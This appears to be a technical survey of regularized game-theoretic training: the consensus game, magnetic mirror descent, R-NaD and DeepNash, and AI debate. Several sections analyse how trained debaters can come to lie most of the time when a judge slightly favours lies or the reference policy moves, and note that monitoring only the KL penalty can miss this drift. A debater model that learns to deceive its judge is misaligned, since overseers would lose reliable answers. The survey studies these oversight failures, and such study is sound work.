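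The players then ran 5,000 rounds of piKL, the anchored search that Jacob and colleagues had earlier used for Diplomacy. In each round, a player estimates the value of each action against the average of the opponent's past strategies, then chooses actions by a softened version of the best-response formula, which approaches the usual one over time. All the main experiments used a temperature of 0.1. With four candidate answers, a round took about 40 microseconds, so the search added about a fifth of a second per question.

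The next table gives LLaMA-13B's accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The second column shows results for the usual method, which ranks answers by their probability under the model. The next two columns are for each player's initial policy before any search, and the last is for the discriminator after search.

| Test | Usual method | Initial generator | Initial discriminator | After search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
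| MMLU (many subjects) | 41.7% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.2% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 51.9% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 61.4% |
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 60.1% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 68.6% |
| RACE-High (harder reading) | 47.9% | 58.9% | 55.1% | 62.8% |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 60.2% | 57.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

On the first five tests, the search beat both policies it started from. But much of the improvement over the usual method came from the initial generator, which accounts for 7.4 of the 9.5 points gained on ARC-Challenge. With LLaMA-7B, the search reached 58.3% on that test, above the 56.0% reported for LLaMA-65B with the usual method.

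On HHH, the search lowered the discriminator's accuracy from 69.2% to 61.1% after it adjusted to a weaker generator. Accuracy rose to 70.6% when Jacob and colleagues anchored the more reliable player more tightly, raising the discriminator's temperature to 1 and lowering the generator's to 0.01.

The gains were smaller when the model had to write its own answers. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often get wrong, LLaMA-13B scored 39.8% using the generator after the search and 39.1% using the initial discriminator. That difference is well within the variation between runs. On grade-school mathematics, the search scored 23.0%, compared with 22.5% for a majority vote over the same 20 samples.

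### Why common interest makes a difference

In the Consensus Game, the two players have identical interests apart from their penalties, so the proof for zero-sum games doesn't apply. A version with two candidate answers shows what can go wrong. The following figures come from solving that version's fixed-point equations, not from the paper.

Suppose each player's reference matches Honolulu with "correct" and Nairobi with "incorrect" 70% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the game has three equilibria. Both players use this truthful matching 99.7% of the time in one, 1.9% of the time in another (the false equilibrium), and somewhere in between in the third. The false equilibrium disappears only if the references favor the truthful matching at least 86% of the time. Lowering the temperature lets it persist even with more truthful references.

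The reference therefore helps partly by giving the search a good starting point. In this example, the search can also reach the truthful equilibrium by starting at a high temperature, where there is only one equilibrium, and following that equilibrium as the temperature falls. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced this path for the logit QRE, and Liu and colleagues use a version with KL penalties to choose among equilibria in games that aren't zero-sum.

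*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) proves that a penalty can select among equilibria in some games where the players share an objective. Its proof requires the best equilibria to form a convex set, so that any mixture of two best equilibria is also a best equilibrium. The Consensus Game fails this condition because, halfway between its truthful and false equilibria, the discriminator can learn nothing about the label from the answer.

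A reference can also break a tie in debate. The payoffs treat Honolulu and Nairobi alike, as would a judge who couldn't tell truth from lies, but the model's existing knowledge favors one of them. Zero-sum debate differs from this example in that it has only one regularized equilibrium, so the starting point doesn't affect the result if training converges. Two debaters also can't both gain by agreeing on a falsehood.

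### Successors to the Consensus Game

*Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) changes the game so that both players earn a reward only if they rank the candidate answers in the same order. With n candidates, this game has n! equilibria, one for each ranking, or 24 with four candidates. To prevent the players from settling on an uninformative equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues require the generator to behave differently when told to be correct and when told to be incorrect. But the players who swap Honolulu and Nairobi also meet this requirement. The method still depends on the language model for each player's initial strategy.

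*Wasserstein Equilibrium Decoding for Reliable Medical Visual Question Answering* (Hagen, Müller and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models that answer open-ended questions about medical images. It added a stopping rule that treats near-synonyms such as "liver" and "hepatic region" as almost the same answer, which cut the number of rounds by about a fifth.

Another model graded the answers. The new version improved Qwen3-VL-2B by 3.5 percentage points on radiology questions and 2.2 on pathology questions, compared with taking the model's single most likely response. With the 8B model, it lost 1.2 points on radiology and gained 1.2 on pathology. With the 4B model, choosing the answer that the verifier (the discriminator's counterpart) scored highest at the start gave 40.9% on radiology, while Zhang and colleagues' original game gave 39.4%. As with the Consensus Game, much of the benefit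 may come from asking the model to check its answers, and less from the equilibrium search.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, object that the Consensus Game rewards agreement even when the discriminator's own assessment is that an answer is wrong. They use several discriminators based on different models and reward each one according to the others' reports. For each pair of discriminators, the method counts how often they give each combination of labels in two separate batches of questions, then multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. A discriminator that always reports "correct" receives no reward, because one row of each table contains only zeros.

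Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns each discriminator at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the others do, and report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods. But a discriminator that always swaps "correct" and "incorrect" earns as much as an honest one, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. Chen and colleagues also keep each policy close to a reference such as truthful reporting, which can break this tie. Honest reports can still be wrong if the discriminators share the same mistaken belief.

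### Games with several moves

The proof for matrix games also covers games with several moves if the penalty applies to each player's distribution over complete plans. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022), in *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, use a penalty that is easier to compute. It sums a penalty at every decision, weighted by the probability that the player's own moves lead there. They prove that their algorithm approaches the set of Nash equilibria even when the game has more than one. The inequality from the matrix-game proof also holds with their penalty in place of KL divergence, so the limit is the Nash equilibrium with the smallest total penalty.

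An AQRE, in which players make a separate soft choice at each decision, can have a different limit. Suppose Alice first states the truth or a lie, then defends it. A good defense works equally well for either, and a bad one always loses. Under her reference policy, she states the truth half the time, but she gives a good defense 10% of the time after stating the truth and 90% of the time after lying.

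If the penalty applies to the whole transcript, Alice's probability of telling the truth approaches 10% as the penalty shrinks to zero, because a well-defended truth is nine times rarer under her reference policy than a well-defended lie. In an AQRE, her opening choice ignores the penalty on her later moves. As the penalty shrinks, she defends both answers well, so they earn the same payoff, and her probability of opening with the truth approaches one half, as in her reference policy. Both limits are Nash equilibria with the same payoff.

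Kuhn poker, a three-card game, is the main test case for which equilibrium R-NaD reaches in games with several moves. The first player's Nash strategies bluff with the lowest card anywhere from never to a third of the time. The Nash strategy with the greatest average entropy across decisions bluffs 20.1% of the time, but Leal found that R-NaD settled at 18.0%.

*The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026) attributes the difference in bluffing to a small shortfall in entropy. R-NaD reached 99.7% of the maximum entropy, but entropy changes so little near its peak that even this shortfall allows a visible difference. When Leal weakened the pull toward the reference, the difference fell from 2.2 to about 1.2 percentage points. With a still weaker pull, the algorithm cycled instead of converging, so the experiment couldn't show whether the difference would disappear completely.

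Leal suggests that the shortfall arises because play reaches some decisions more often than others, but hasn't tested this. A change of target alone wouldn't explain it, because weighting the entropy of the first player's decisions by how often equilibrium play reaches them moves the best bluffing rate only from 20.1% to 20.2%.

The initial reference had a larger effect. When Leal biased it toward or away from betting, R-NaD reached exact Nash equilibria that bluffed between 8% and 18% of the time. These equilibria all earn the same against a perfect opponent but can earn different amounts against a flawed one. Leal compared the equilibria that R-NaD and CFR+ found from a uniform start, using opponents who folded or called too often. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's equilibrium did at least as well as CFR+'s against every such opponent, though the difference was always below 0.02 chips per hand. In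 the matrix games, neither was consistently better.

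## Which training algorithms reach these equilibria?

These equilibria predict a debater's behavior only if training reaches them. The simplest way to train two opponents is to repeatedly shift each one's strategy in the direction that currently raises its payoff. In many zero-sum games this process never converges, but a KL penalty can make it converge if the updates are small enough relative to the penalty's strength.

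### Why plain gradient play cycles

In matching pennies with equal stakes, Alice wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. If Alice shows heads slightly more often than that, Bob gains by showing more tails. Once he mostly shows tails, Alice gains by showing tails too, which gives Bob a reason to return to heads. Alice then follows him, and the cycle repeats.

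To see this in numbers, let a and b be the amounts by which Alice's and Bob's probabilities of heads exceed one half. Alice's expected payoff is 4ab. She raises it fastest by changing a in proportion to 4b, and Bob lowers it fastest by changing b in proportion to −4a. If both take a step of size η at the same time, a becomes a + 4ηb and b becomes b − 4ηa. Squaring and adding gives

new distance² = (1 + 16η²) × old distance²,

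where distance² is a² + b². Every step therefore takes the players further from equilibrium, and smaller steps only slow this down. With η = 0.05, the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.5 in about 82 steps. By then, each player swings between showing almost only heads and almost only tails.

Training can also cycle in the checking game, because each player's best reply depends on how the other plays. Developers who stopped training at the wrong moment could deploy a debater that nearly always lies, even though it would lie only one time in 11 at equilibrium. The two-answer debate doesn't cycle, because honesty earns more whatever the opponent does.

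The players' average strategy over a full cycle is close to 50/50, and several classical algorithms use such averages to find equilibria. But developers usually deploy a model's latest weights. Playing the average strategy would mean keeping many past versions of the model and picking one at random for each debate.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, introduced an algorithm whose latest strategy converges. They call it magnetic mirror descent (MMD), and they call the reference policy the magnet. At step t, Alice has the strategy x_t, and Q_t(a) is the payoff of action a against Bob's current strategy. Her next strategy is the x that maximizes

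Σ x(a)Q_t(a) − τ KL(x‖x₀) − (1/η) KL(x‖x_t).

- The payoff term moves her toward actions that currently do well.
- The pull toward the magnet x₀ is the usual KL penalty, with temperature τ.
- The pull toward her current policy x_t limits how far she moves in one step. A larger step size η makes this pull weaker.

Alice needs the pull toward her current policy because she measured her payoffs against a strategy that Bob is about to change. Bob makes the same update with his own payoffs.

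The maximization has an exact solution:

x_{t+1}(a) ∝ [ x_t(a) · x₀(a)^(τη) · exp(ηQ_t(a)) ]^(1/(1+τη)),

where ∝ means that Alice scales the results so that they sum to one. If training has stopped changing her strategy, x_{t+1} and x_t are the same. Solving the equation then gives x(a) ∝ x₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ), the best-response formula for the KL-regularized equilibrium. The step size η has dropped out, so it affects how training gets to the equilibrium but not where the equilibrium is.

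In the two-answer debate with Δ = 0.2, τ = 0.1 and a reference that lies 30% of the time, suppose Alice starts at the reference and uses a step size of 1. By the formula above, her lying rate falls to 26% after one step, 11% after 10 and 5.6% after 50, close to the equilibrium rate of 5.5%.

### The convergence theorem

Sokota and colleagues prove that MMD converges if

η ≤ τ/L²,

where L measures how strongly one player's payoffs can react to a change in the other's strategy. In a matrix game, L is the largest payoff in absolute value. At every step, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current pair of strategies shrinks at least by a factor of 1/(1 + ητ).

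The theorem covers every zero-sum matrix game, as long as the reference, uniform or not, gives every action some probability. It also covers games with several moves if the players use sequence-form strategies and a matching penalty. Both players must know the exact payoff of every action at each step, and the theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

Matching pennies shows why the step size has to be small compared with the temperature. With 50/50 references and strategies already close to equilibrium, each MMD step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 + η²)/(1 + ητ)², where distance is measured in each player's log-odds of showing heads. The numerator comes from the players' reactions to each other, which push them away from equilibrium, and the denominator comes from the penalty, which pulls them back.

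| Temperature τ | Step size η | Change in squared distance per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.1 | +1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | +2.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | +0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01% |

In the second and last rows, which use the largest step size the theorem allows, the distance shrinks exactly as fast as the theorem guarantees. So a penalty alone doesn't stop the cycling. Developers who lower the temperature to reduce lying may also have to use a smaller step size.

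The worst-case number of training steps rises quickly as the temperature τ falls. If a debater's payoff is its probability of winning minus one half, L is at most 0.5. With the largest allowed step size, reducing the divergence a thousandfold then takes up to about 180 steps at τ = 0.1, 17,000 at τ = 0.01 and 1.7 million at τ = 0.001. In the two-answer debate, MMD converges at any step size because neither player's best strategy depends on the other's.

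### Tests on small games

Sokota and colleagues first tested MMD on four matrix games taken from a two-player version of Diplomacy, the largest with 50 actions per player. When both players knew the exact payoffs, MMD and two rival algorithms all converged exponentially fast. MMD was the fastest when each algorithm used the largest step size its theorem allows, and all three converged faster with larger steps.

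In another test, each player saw only the payoff of the action it had just played, which is closer to how a debater learns. No theorem guaranteed convergence here, but the strategies still approached the regularized equilibrium on average over 30 runs as the team gradually reduced the step size.

They also tested MMD on four small games with several moves, which were Kuhn poker, six-card Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Dark Hex. In Liar's Dice, players make claims about dice they can't all see. In Dark Hex, they try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. MMD converged exponentially fast in the form the theorem covers. It also converged when they applied the update separately at each decision, though they have no proof for that case.

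A fixed temperature leaves some distance from Nash play, so the team tried two ways to remove that distance. The first was annealing, or gradually reducing the temperature. In Kuhn poker, τ and η both started at 1 and fell as 1/√t, reaching 0.01 after 10,000 steps. The second was to keep the temperature at 1 and slowly move the magnet toward the current policy.

They compared both versions of MMD with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for solving games such as poker. At each decision, CFR tracks how much better each action would have done than the player's actual strategy, then shifts toward the actions that would have done better. Its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. Both versions of MMD were competitive with CFR or better, and their latest strategies converged without averaging. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, performed best overall. In Leduc poker,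 MMD reached an exploitability of about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier regularized method had needed 200,000. The moving magnet sometimes converged much faster than annealing.

In the Diplomacy games, the team annealed the temperature but kept the step size at 0.1, so MMD soon stopped meeting the theorem's condition. CFR was ahead at first, but MMD tended to catch up. The condition is sufficient for convergence, but this result suggests that practical runs may not need to meet it throughout.

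### Do ordinary algorithms work too?

Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks on two larger games, Dark Hex on a bigger board and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. They estimated exploitability by freezing each trained policy and training a new opponent against it for 10 million steps. The policies trained with MMD became less exploitable as training continued. This didn't happen reliably with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training game players and language models.

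PPO's settings may have been the reason. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that PPO already has the same three ingredients as MMD. It raises the expected payoff, usually has an entropy bonus, and limits the size of each update. They compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs on five games, including versions of Dark Hex, Liar's Dice and hidden-move tic-tac-toe. Players can face 6 million to 27 million distinguishable situations in these games, but the team's software computes exploitability exactly in under two minutes.

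MMD, PPO and a variant of PPO performed about equally well, and none of the four more specialized algorithms beat them. Those four were regularized Nash dynamics, an adaptation of CFR to neural networks, an algorithm that trains against an average of its past strategies, and one that builds up a population of opponents.

The strength of the entropy bonus had a large effect on exploitability, which was lowest on average with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2. Popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. With a limited training budget, the lowest temperature is therefore not the best one, because a weak bonus allows play closer to Nash in theory, but training may not reach it. PPO often rescales its payoff estimates, so these coefficients don't translate directly into a temperature τ for debate.

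Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each rival approach, and that all the algorithms might have improved with more than 10 million steps.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, uses the same approach in a much larger game. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained the program entirely by self-play, as described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. One network arranges the pieces and is trained with an entropy bonus. Another chooses moves and is trained with a KL penalty toward a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it.

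As training goes on, the team weakens both kinds of regularization. It also limits the size of updates and gradually makes them smaller. When the team weakened the regularization too slowly, the program didn't develop its full playing strength. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play lost variety, which left it less able to learn and often easy to exploit.

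Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew the program wouldn't adapt to his play and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training cost less than $8,000 and used about one thirtieth as many games as the earlier program DeepNash. The match is good evidence that Ataraxos is hard for a person to exploit, but it doesn't measure exploitability, because a stronger opponent might find a weakness Niemeijer missed.

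Before each move in the match, Ataraxos simulated possible continuations and made one more MMD update for the current position. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues removed the two pulls from this update one at a time.

| Version | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| No extra update | 2095 |
| Full update | 2218 |
| Without the pull toward the magnet | 2174 |
| Without the pull toward the network's policy | 1733 |

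Without the pull toward its existing policy, the program did much worse than if it had made no extra update. It overfitted to quirks of its own network, which played both sides in the simulations. Removing the magnet had a much smaller effect, and the error ranges with and without it overlap. These figures come from a single update to a trained policy, so they don't measure how much the magnet matters over a whole training run.

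*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents an agent for an online strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map. The paper describes its method as plain policy-gradient self-play. The agent always trained against its current self, without past opponents or human games, and its only reward was for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it ranked first on the public ladder for ten weeks in a row and beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

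The "plain" agent was still regularized. It had an entropy bonus to stop the policy from collapsing onto narrow strategies, and it used PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update. The team left out only the KL penalty toward the previous policy, and training stayed stable. Replacing the entropy bonus with regularization toward several hand-written policies gave no improvement.

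The Generals.io result suggests that developers have some freedom in how they limit each update and may not need elaborate pools of opponents. Straka and colleagues compared three schedules for reducing the bonus and the learning rate, with one run each, and all three reached similar strength. But each run had a bonus, so the result doesn't show that self-play works without regularization. The researchers also judged the agent by its wins and ratings, and a player can beat every human and still have a weakness that a specially trained opponent could exploit.

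They did find a method similar to strategy averaging that takes little compute. They deployed a version whose weights were a moving average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations. From iteration 4,000 onward, this averaged version always beat the latest one, by an average margin equivalent to winning about 59% of games. They suggest that it won because it retained skill against opponents that the latest version no longer faced.

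These game programs used uniform or nearly uniform references, not language models. A uniform reference suits a game with a short list of legal moves. But a debater has far more ways to lie, and a uniform reference could make it lie almost all the time, as in the earlier example with 999 lies. The results are therefore better evidence about how to reach a regularized equilibrium than about which reference to choose.

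### Nash learning from human feedback

Language-model developers already train toward a KL-regularized equilibrium in a game simpler than debate. The usual way to learn from human preferences gives each response a single score, which cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nash learning from human feedback instead treats the comparison as a game in which two policies respond to the same prompt and each tries to have its response preferred.

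Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, write the objective, with the notation changed to match the rest of this discussion, as

P(x beats y) − τ KL(x‖x₀) + τ KL(y‖x₀),

which one player maximizes and the other minimizes. This is the shared objective from earlier, with the chance of being preferred as the payoff and the same reference for both players. The equilibrium is unique. Swapping the players would give another equilibrium, so both must have the same strategy, and developers need to train only one model. Unlike debaters, the two players don't answer each other's arguments, so neither can expose a false claim in the other's response.

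INPO, one method for finding this equilibrium, approximates a mirror descent update by comparing responses sampled from the current model. Nan and colleagues prove that it can need very many samples when the penalty τ is weak. In a problem they construct, the model stays a fixed distance from equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ while the total number of samples is below roughly δ exp(1/(4τ))/4. With δ = 0.5, this limit is less than 2 at τ = 0.1, about 34,000 at τ = 0.02, and about 9 billion at τ = 0.01.

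The MMD theorem has no such exponential factor because it assumes that the players know the payoff of every action, even those they almost never use. A language model learns only from sampled responses. In the refutation game, Bob's low refutation rate during training might therefore reflect a lack of exploration as well as the penalty.

ENPO trains a separate explorer policy to find responses that reveal poorly understood parts of the game, and compares them with responses from earlier versions of the model. It also adds a term that raises the probability of the model's own recent responses, which keeps the updates stable. The method provably removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ, assuming a finite set of possible policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly all the updates the method needs. A practical version improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct more consistently than the other preference-training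 methods tested. Those comparisons used benchmark scores, which measure response quality, not distance from equilibrium.

### No-regret algorithms for debate

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyzes debate using regret, the extra payoff a player would have earned by always using the best single action in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, the exploitability of the players' average strategies equals the sum of their average regrets per round. If each debater's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average strategies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

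Standard algorithms are difficult to use here because they have to consider every possible argument. Chen and colleagues assume access to an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Even an exact oracle doesn't make learning efficient in every game. But if the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to √(T ln N), where N is the number of possible arguments.

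The logarithm greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. There are N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit responses, but ln N is only about 693. Ignoring constant factors, about 280,000 rounds would reduce each player's average regret to 0.05 and the exploitability of their average strategies to 0.1.

If the noise follows the same extreme-value distribution as the random errors behind the logit formula, the chance of choosing each argument is exactly a logit response to the opponent's past play. Total payoff differences grow over the rounds while the noise stays the same size, so the effective temperature falls, much as it does in annealing.

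In the factoring example, an oracle for Bob would have to find the false claim, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues count each oracle call as one unit of time, so their result doesn't remove that obstacle.

Their theorems also don't establish whether the equilibrium answer is true. For that, they rely on Irving and colleagues' argument that honesty is optimal if lies are harder to tell convincingly than to refute. A no-regret algorithm will learn to lie if the judge favors lies.

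Chen and colleagues tested the effect of noise on debates about 100 reading comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. In one version, the team added noise to the probabilities shown to the debaters and had the debaters sample their words at random. The judge then chose the right answer significantly more often than without any randomness (p = 0.045). But the team didn't train the models, so the experiment doesn't test whether the algorithm reaches an equilibrium.

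### Training debaters against each other

Experiments that train debaters have restrained them in different ways. Guan and Hou used a KL penalty, which didn't prevent exploitative play. Kenton and colleagues used word limits, and their solver stayed accurate when it faced a critic.

Reedi and colleagues evolved prompts without a KL penalty. They kept the prompts varied by evolving each of seven categories separately, which stopped one successful style from replacing all the others. The gap between accuracy on training questions and on new ones was up to 13.94% smaller for competing prompts than for cooperating pairs.

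They ranked the prompts by tournament ratings, which don't measure the distance from equilibrium. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament where most players choose rock, a player who always chooses paper gets the highest rating but loses every game to an opponent who always chooses scissors. Matches between earlier and later versions of a debater, like those Kenton and colleagues ran, are more informative because they can reveal an earlier version that the current one can no longer beat.

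Training an opponent without the KL penalty against a frozen debater comes closer to measuring the debater's exploitability. The opponent's payoff above the value of the game is only a lower bound on that exploitability, because the opponent may not have found the winning argument.

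## What happens to honesty when the reference itself moves?

If the reference is fixed and sometimes lies, the debaters also lie sometimes at equilibrium. Lowering the temperature to remove these lies makes training slower and less stable. Developers can instead keep the temperature fixed and periodically replace the reference with the trained model, which moves play toward a Nash equilibrium of the unregularized debate. This removes the remaining lies if the judge favors honesty, but if the judge slightly favors a lie, each replacement takes the debaters further from the honest model they started with.

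### Regularized Nash dynamics

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, developed the best-known method of this kind, now called regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD). It repeats three steps:

1. Change the reward. When Alice plays a and Bob plays b, Alice receives A_ab − τ ln(x(a)/x₀(a)) + τ ln(y(b)/y₀(b)), and Bob receives the negative of this.
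2. Let both players learn until their strategies stop changing.
3. Make these strategies the new references x₀ and y₀, and return to step 1.

The average of the changed reward is the objective both players shared in the earlier derivation, so Step 2 ends at the unique KL-regularized equilibrium.

In step 2, the players follow the replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory in which the probability of each action grows in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the player's average payoff. With ordinary rewards, the players' strategies cycle in games such as matching pennies. With the changed reward, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current strategies shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt), where t is the training time.

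*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) illustrates the steps with matching pennies at τ = 0.2. Both reference policies start at 99.9% heads. After one round, Alice shows heads 89.6% of the time and Bob 26.3%. Solving the best-response formulas for two more rounds gives 47% for Alice and 39% for Bob, then 48% and 50%. Both players are then close to the Nash equilibrium of 50%, although the temperature never changed.

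### Why play approaches a Nash equilibrium

Each round brings the players closer to every Nash equilibrium of the original game. For matrix games, we can prove this from the best-response formula. Let (x_k, y_k) be the strategies after round k and (x\*, y\*) any Nash equilibrium.

1. In round k, Alice's reference is x_{k−1}, so τ ln(x_k(a)/x_{k−1}(a)) equals her payoff (Ay_k)ₐ plus a constant. Multiply by x\*(a) − x_k(a) and add up over all actions. This gives τ[KL(x\*‖x_{k−1}) − KL(x\*‖x_k) − KL(x_k‖x_{k−1})] = (x\* − x_k)ᵀAy_k.
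2. The same steps for Bob give the same expression in y on the left and −x_kᵀA(y\* − y_k) on the right.
3. Add the two equations. The terms in x_kᵀAy_k cancel, leaving x\*ᵀAy_k − x_kᵀAy\* on the right. The first term is at least v and the second is at most v, so the difference can't be negative.

Writing D_k for KL(x\*‖x_k) + KL(y\*‖y_k), the result is

D_k ≤ D_{k−1} − [KL(x_k‖x_{k−1}) + KL(y_k‖y_{k−1})].

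The distance to equilibrium falls in each round by at least the distance the players moved. It can't fall below zero, so the moves must eventually become tiny. If the strategies stop moving while every action still has some probability, each player's actions all earn the same payoff, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues prove a version of this inequality for games with several moves. Their convergence theorem requires every Nash equilibrium to be interior, meaning it gives every action positive probability. They conjecture that the result holds without this condition. An equilibrium where the debaters never lie isn't interior, so the theorem doesn't cover the outcome proponents of debate hope for. In simple debates, however, we can directly calculate what happens.

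### How repetition changes the lying rate

In the two-answer debate, each round multiplies the odds of lying by exp(−Δ/τ). If the honesty margin Δ stays the same, then after k rounds

odds of lying = original reference's odds × exp(−kΔ/τ).

The result after k rounds is the same as for one round at temperature τ/k. With Δ = 0.2, τ = 0.1 and an initial reference that lies 30% of the time, the debater lies 5.5% of the time after one round, 0.8% after two and 0.1% after three.

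The same formula applies when the judge favors the lie. The next table starts from a reference that is honest 95% of the time, with τ = 0.1.

| Rounds | Judge favors the truth (Δ = +0.05) | Judge favors the lie (Δ = −0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the reference) | 5% lies | 5% lies |
| 1 | 3.1% lies | 8% lies |
| 5 | 0.4% lies | 39% lies |
| 10 | 0.04% lies | 89% lies |

With a margin of −0.05, a liar beats an honest debater only 55% of the time. The debater would lie 8% of the time under a fixed reference, however long training continued, but eventually always lies when the reference moves.

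A higher temperature only delays this. Lies become the majority after about (τ/|Δ|) ln(h/(1 − h)) rounds, where h is the original reference's rate of honesty. In this example that is about six rounds, and doubling the temperature doubles that number. A more honest original reference doesn't delay it by much. If the reference is honest 99.9% of the time, lies become the majority after about 14 rounds.

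Developers could miss the change if they monitored only the penalty. In this example, the divergence between consecutive rounds' models never exceeds about 0.03, but after ten rounds the divergence from the original model is 2.3.

In the earlier example, the judge favors the truth by 0.3 on 80% of questions and the lie by 0.2 on the rest. The starting reference lies 5% of the time. As the reference moves, overall lying rises to 5.8% after one round, 15% after two and 19% after three, and it approaches 20%, even though the judge favors the truth by 0.2 on average.

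A rare but convincing lie can also become dominant. In the earlier example with such a lie, at τ = 0.1, the total rate of lying is 8% after one round, 19% after two and 99% after five.

### When the opponent adapts too

If Alice's margin depends on Bob's play, it can change from round to round. Multiplying the best-response formulas for all the rounds gives

x_k(a) ∝ x₀(a) exp( [Q₁(a) + … + Q_k(a)]/τ ),

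where Q_j(a) is the payoff of action a against Bob's strategy in round j. Alice therefore plays as if she were responding, at a temperature of τ/k, to the average of Bob's strategies over the rounds. This can differ a lot from lowering the temperature with a fixed reference.

In the refutation game, the difference favors honesty. Suppose Alice's original reference lies 30% of the time, Bob's refutes once in 1,000 attempts, and τ = 0.1. Solving the two players' formulas numerically in each round gives these rates:

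| Rounds | Bob refutes | Alice lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the references) | 0.1% | 30% |
| 1 | 8% | 64% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% |
| 3 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.8% |

With fixed references, Alice would still lie 8.7% of the time at τ = 0.01, because Bob's reference would keep pulling him back toward almost never refuting. When the reference moves, the next round starts from what he has already learned, so nothing pulls him back and he keeps refuting 59% of the time even after the lies have almost stopped. But developers who stopped after one round would have a debater that lies more than twice as often as the original.

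In the checking game, Alice lies 1 time in 11 at the Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is interior, so the convergence theorem applies. Starting from references where Alice lies 1% of the time and Bob challenges 10% of the time, with τ = 0.1, she lies 16% of the time after one round, 12% after two and about 9% from the third round on. Moving the reference removes the extra lies that Bob's penalty caused, but Alice still lies at the Nash rate.

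### DeepNash

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues used R-NaD to train DeepNash to play Stratego. A game often lasts hundreds of moves, and there are about 10⁵³⁵ possible states, compared with 10³⁶⁰ in Go. Poker programs work out what the opponent might be holding, but Stratego has too many possibilities for that, so DeepNash chooses its moves with a neural network and no search.

The network learned only by playing itself, at a temperature of 0.2. Training took 7.21 million steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games. It ran on 1,024 nodes of Google's specialized AI chips, 768 for learning and 256 for playing. The team replaced the reference every 10,000 steps at first and every 100,000 steps later. To avoid a sudden jump in rewards, they blended the old reference into the new one over the first half of each round.

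DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs, although it had never trained against them. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against strong human players on the online platform Gravon and won 42, which put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings there. Like Ataraxos's match against Niemeijer, these games don't measure exploitability.

DeepNash also learned to bluff without being shown examples. In one game it chased a strong enemy piece with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as though the Scout were the strongest. The opponent attacked the Scout with a Spy, which can capture the strongest piece, and lost the Spy. Stratego rewards bluffing, and a moving reference doesn't keep a player close to a model that never bluffs.

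Even after all these rounds, the network gave small probabilities to obvious blunders, and these add up over a long game. If a player has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blundering on each move, there is a 63% chance of at least one blunder in 1,000 moves. An opponent can exploit this by making harmless waiting moves until the blunder comes.

DeepNash drops every move with a probability below 3%. It then rounds the remaining probabilities up to multiples of 1/16 (1/32 when placing its pieces), starting with the most likely move, and stops when they add up to one. This removes most blunders but keeps play unpredictable. DeepNash's training also used a similar filter toward the end.

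The same filter would remove a lie that a debater tells 0.8% of the time, but not one it tells 5.5% of the time. If the truth can be worded in many ways, the filter could also leave only the lie, as purification can, so developers would have to group outputs by meaning first.

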